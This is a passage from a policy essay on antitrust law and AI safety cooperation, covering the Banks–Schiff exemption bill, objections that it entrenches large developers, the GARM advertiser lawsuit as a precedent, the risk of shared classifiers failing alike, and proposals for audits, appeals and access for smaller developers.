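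The administration was also suspicious of AI companies' request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. It called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect established companies from newcomers, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation while also seeking permission to limit development together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks.

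Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, but objects to the largest companies deciding who writes them and who takes part. His objection resembles Douek's complaint about shared content moderation, though Douek was concerned with users' speech, while Gomez runs a competing company.

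Supporters reply that the bill is much narrower than a general licence to cooperate. Companies would carry the burden of proof, and the Justice Department would hear about a coordinated delay before it began. In the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), the policy group American Compass acknowledged that exchanges between rivals can harm competition but thought the bill kept that risk small. The advocacy group Encode AI argued there that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" about threats. Schnabel and Crane add that a legal protection would help small developers most, because they can least afford a long legal review.

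These replies are convincing for information about attacks but weaker for delays, where a company's security and commercial reasons can be hard to separate. A leading developer that persuades its rivals to wait may both reduce a risk and protect its lead. Most of the opposition since September has concerned a slowdown, but the bill covers delays and threat information together, so opposition to one can block both. Congress could avoid this by passing the protection for threat information separately.

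The antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another objected to letting the agencies weigh safety against competition at all, because that would open antitrust cases to other social goals. Agencies can change guidance faster than Congress can amend a law, which helps when the technology changes quickly. However, guidance would not have prevented the September lawsuit.

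Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that state governments can also authorise coordination on safety without breaching federal antitrust law. Under a long-standing Supreme Court doctrine, federal antitrust law doesn't apply to private conduct that a state clearly authorises and actively supervises. The supervision could be an advantage, because a public official would have to review what the companies did, which the Banks–Schiff bill doesn't require.

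### The advertisers who shared definitions of harmful content

Advertisers have already faced a lawsuit over joint standards for harmful content. In 2019, the World Federation of Advertisers set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which published common definitions of harmful material, such as terrorist content and hate speech, to help advertisers keep their ads away from it.

In August 2024 Musk's social network X sued the federation and several advertisers in a federal court in Texas. X alleged that they had used GARM to organise an illegal boycott after Musk bought the company, then called Twitter, and that this had cost it billions of dollars. The federation denied wrongdoing but closed GARM within days, saying the allegations had drained its resources. No court had yet ruled on whether the alliance had broken the law.

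AI developers that agreed on a definition of dangerous chemistry questions could face a similar claim, perhaps from a company whose product depended on answers they all refused. The comparison isn't exact, because GARM's members were deciding what to buy, while AI developers would be deciding what to supply. Far fewer people would also defend helping someone build a chemical weapon than would defend controversial speech. The claim would be more plausible if developers agreed to refuse disputed requests, such as those for exploit code that security researchers use every day.

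The Banks–Schiff bill might not protect an organisation in GARM's position. The exemption is a defence that the accused company has to prove, so a plaintiff could still bring the case, and a small standards body could run out of money before it won. The safest arrangement under current law is probably to publish the definitions and let each developer decide separately whether to follow them, which would also allow developers to refuse different things.

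### How the rules could make failures more or less alike

A legal rule that discourages warnings can leave the same flaw open at several companies. Suppose four developers share a flaw, which an attacker can use until the last of them repairs it. Each would find it independently after ten weeks on average. With random waiting times, the last developer would find it after an average of 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or about 21 weeks. If the first to find it could warn the others immediately, all four would know after an average of 2.5 weeks. If its lawyers needed eight weeks to approve the warning, the average would be about ten weeks.

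The Banks–Schiff bill would shorten that delay, but it gives companies the same protection whether they share a warning or a finished classifier. A warning lets each developer repair its safeguards in its own way, as the makers of gene synthesis screening software did, whereas developers that use a common classifier all miss the same things. A common classifier may still be worth having where a developer's own safeguards are poor, but the bill gives companies no reason to check how much their safeguards already overlap before they adopt one.

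Lawmakers and standards bodies can also favour one supplier without meaning to. If the new authority approved only one filter, other suppliers might leave the market, and developers would have few alternatives when someone found a way past the approved one. In its statement supporting the bill, Google welcomed the chance to collaborate on standards and benchmarks as well as threats, so at least one large developer expects the exemption to cover all three.

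Sometimes a supplier deliberately influences a standard. In the 1970s an executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety device also sat on the committee that interpreted an engineering society's safety code. He helped arrange an official reply, which his company's salespeople used to suggest that a new competitor's device was unsafe. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law. An AI standards body could face the same problem if employees of a company that sells a safety classifier helped decide which classifiers passed.

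Antitrust law can therefore protect variety by giving an excluded supplier a way to challenge its exclusion. It also gives companies a reason to make their own decisions. If ten developers receive a warning about an account and all close it under a joint agreement, they may have organised a boycott. They are in a better legal position, and less likely to repeat one company's mistake, if each investigates first, as Lantern's rules require.

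The bill would let the Attorney General seek an injunction against cooperation that was likely to increase the covered risks overall, even if the companies had acted in good faith. In principle, this could apply to a shared filter that made an attack more likely to succeed against every developer using it. But the Attorney General would need evidence of how often the developers' safeguards failed together, which the bill doesn't require anyone to collect. The cooperation would also have to violate antitrust law, so the Attorney General couldn't use this power against a filter that made people less safe without harming competition. The covered risks don't include refusing legitimate users, so an increase in false alarms shared across developers wouldn't count.

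### Audit, appeal and access for smaller developers

The bill requires recipients to have internal controls, but it doesn't require an independent check of those controls or of what companies exchange. Companies could agree on a limit that affected thousands of researchers, who might never learn of it because the notice to the Justice Department is secret. The bill gives those researchers no appeal. They could sue if the agreement broke antitrust law and fell outside the exemption, but they would first have to find out about it.

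Small developers could use the exemption on the same terms as large ones, but nobody would have to include them. The Frontier Model Forum has no start-ups among its members, and the bill would let those members share more with one another without sharing anything with outsiders. Congress could make the exemption conditional on offering reports of serious vulnerabilities to every affected developer that can keep them secure. It could also require independent checks of shared tools, with published figures on how often different developers' systems miss the same harmful content or refuse the same requests.

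The planned standards body may do better on audits, because it is meant to certify outside auditors. Those auditors would be more independent if the companies they audited did not control their certification. For appeals, the standards body could let an outside organization review its decisions, a feature of FINRA's system that it has so far left out. Small developers would also need votes on the standards, so that the largest companies could not set tests that only they can afford to pass.
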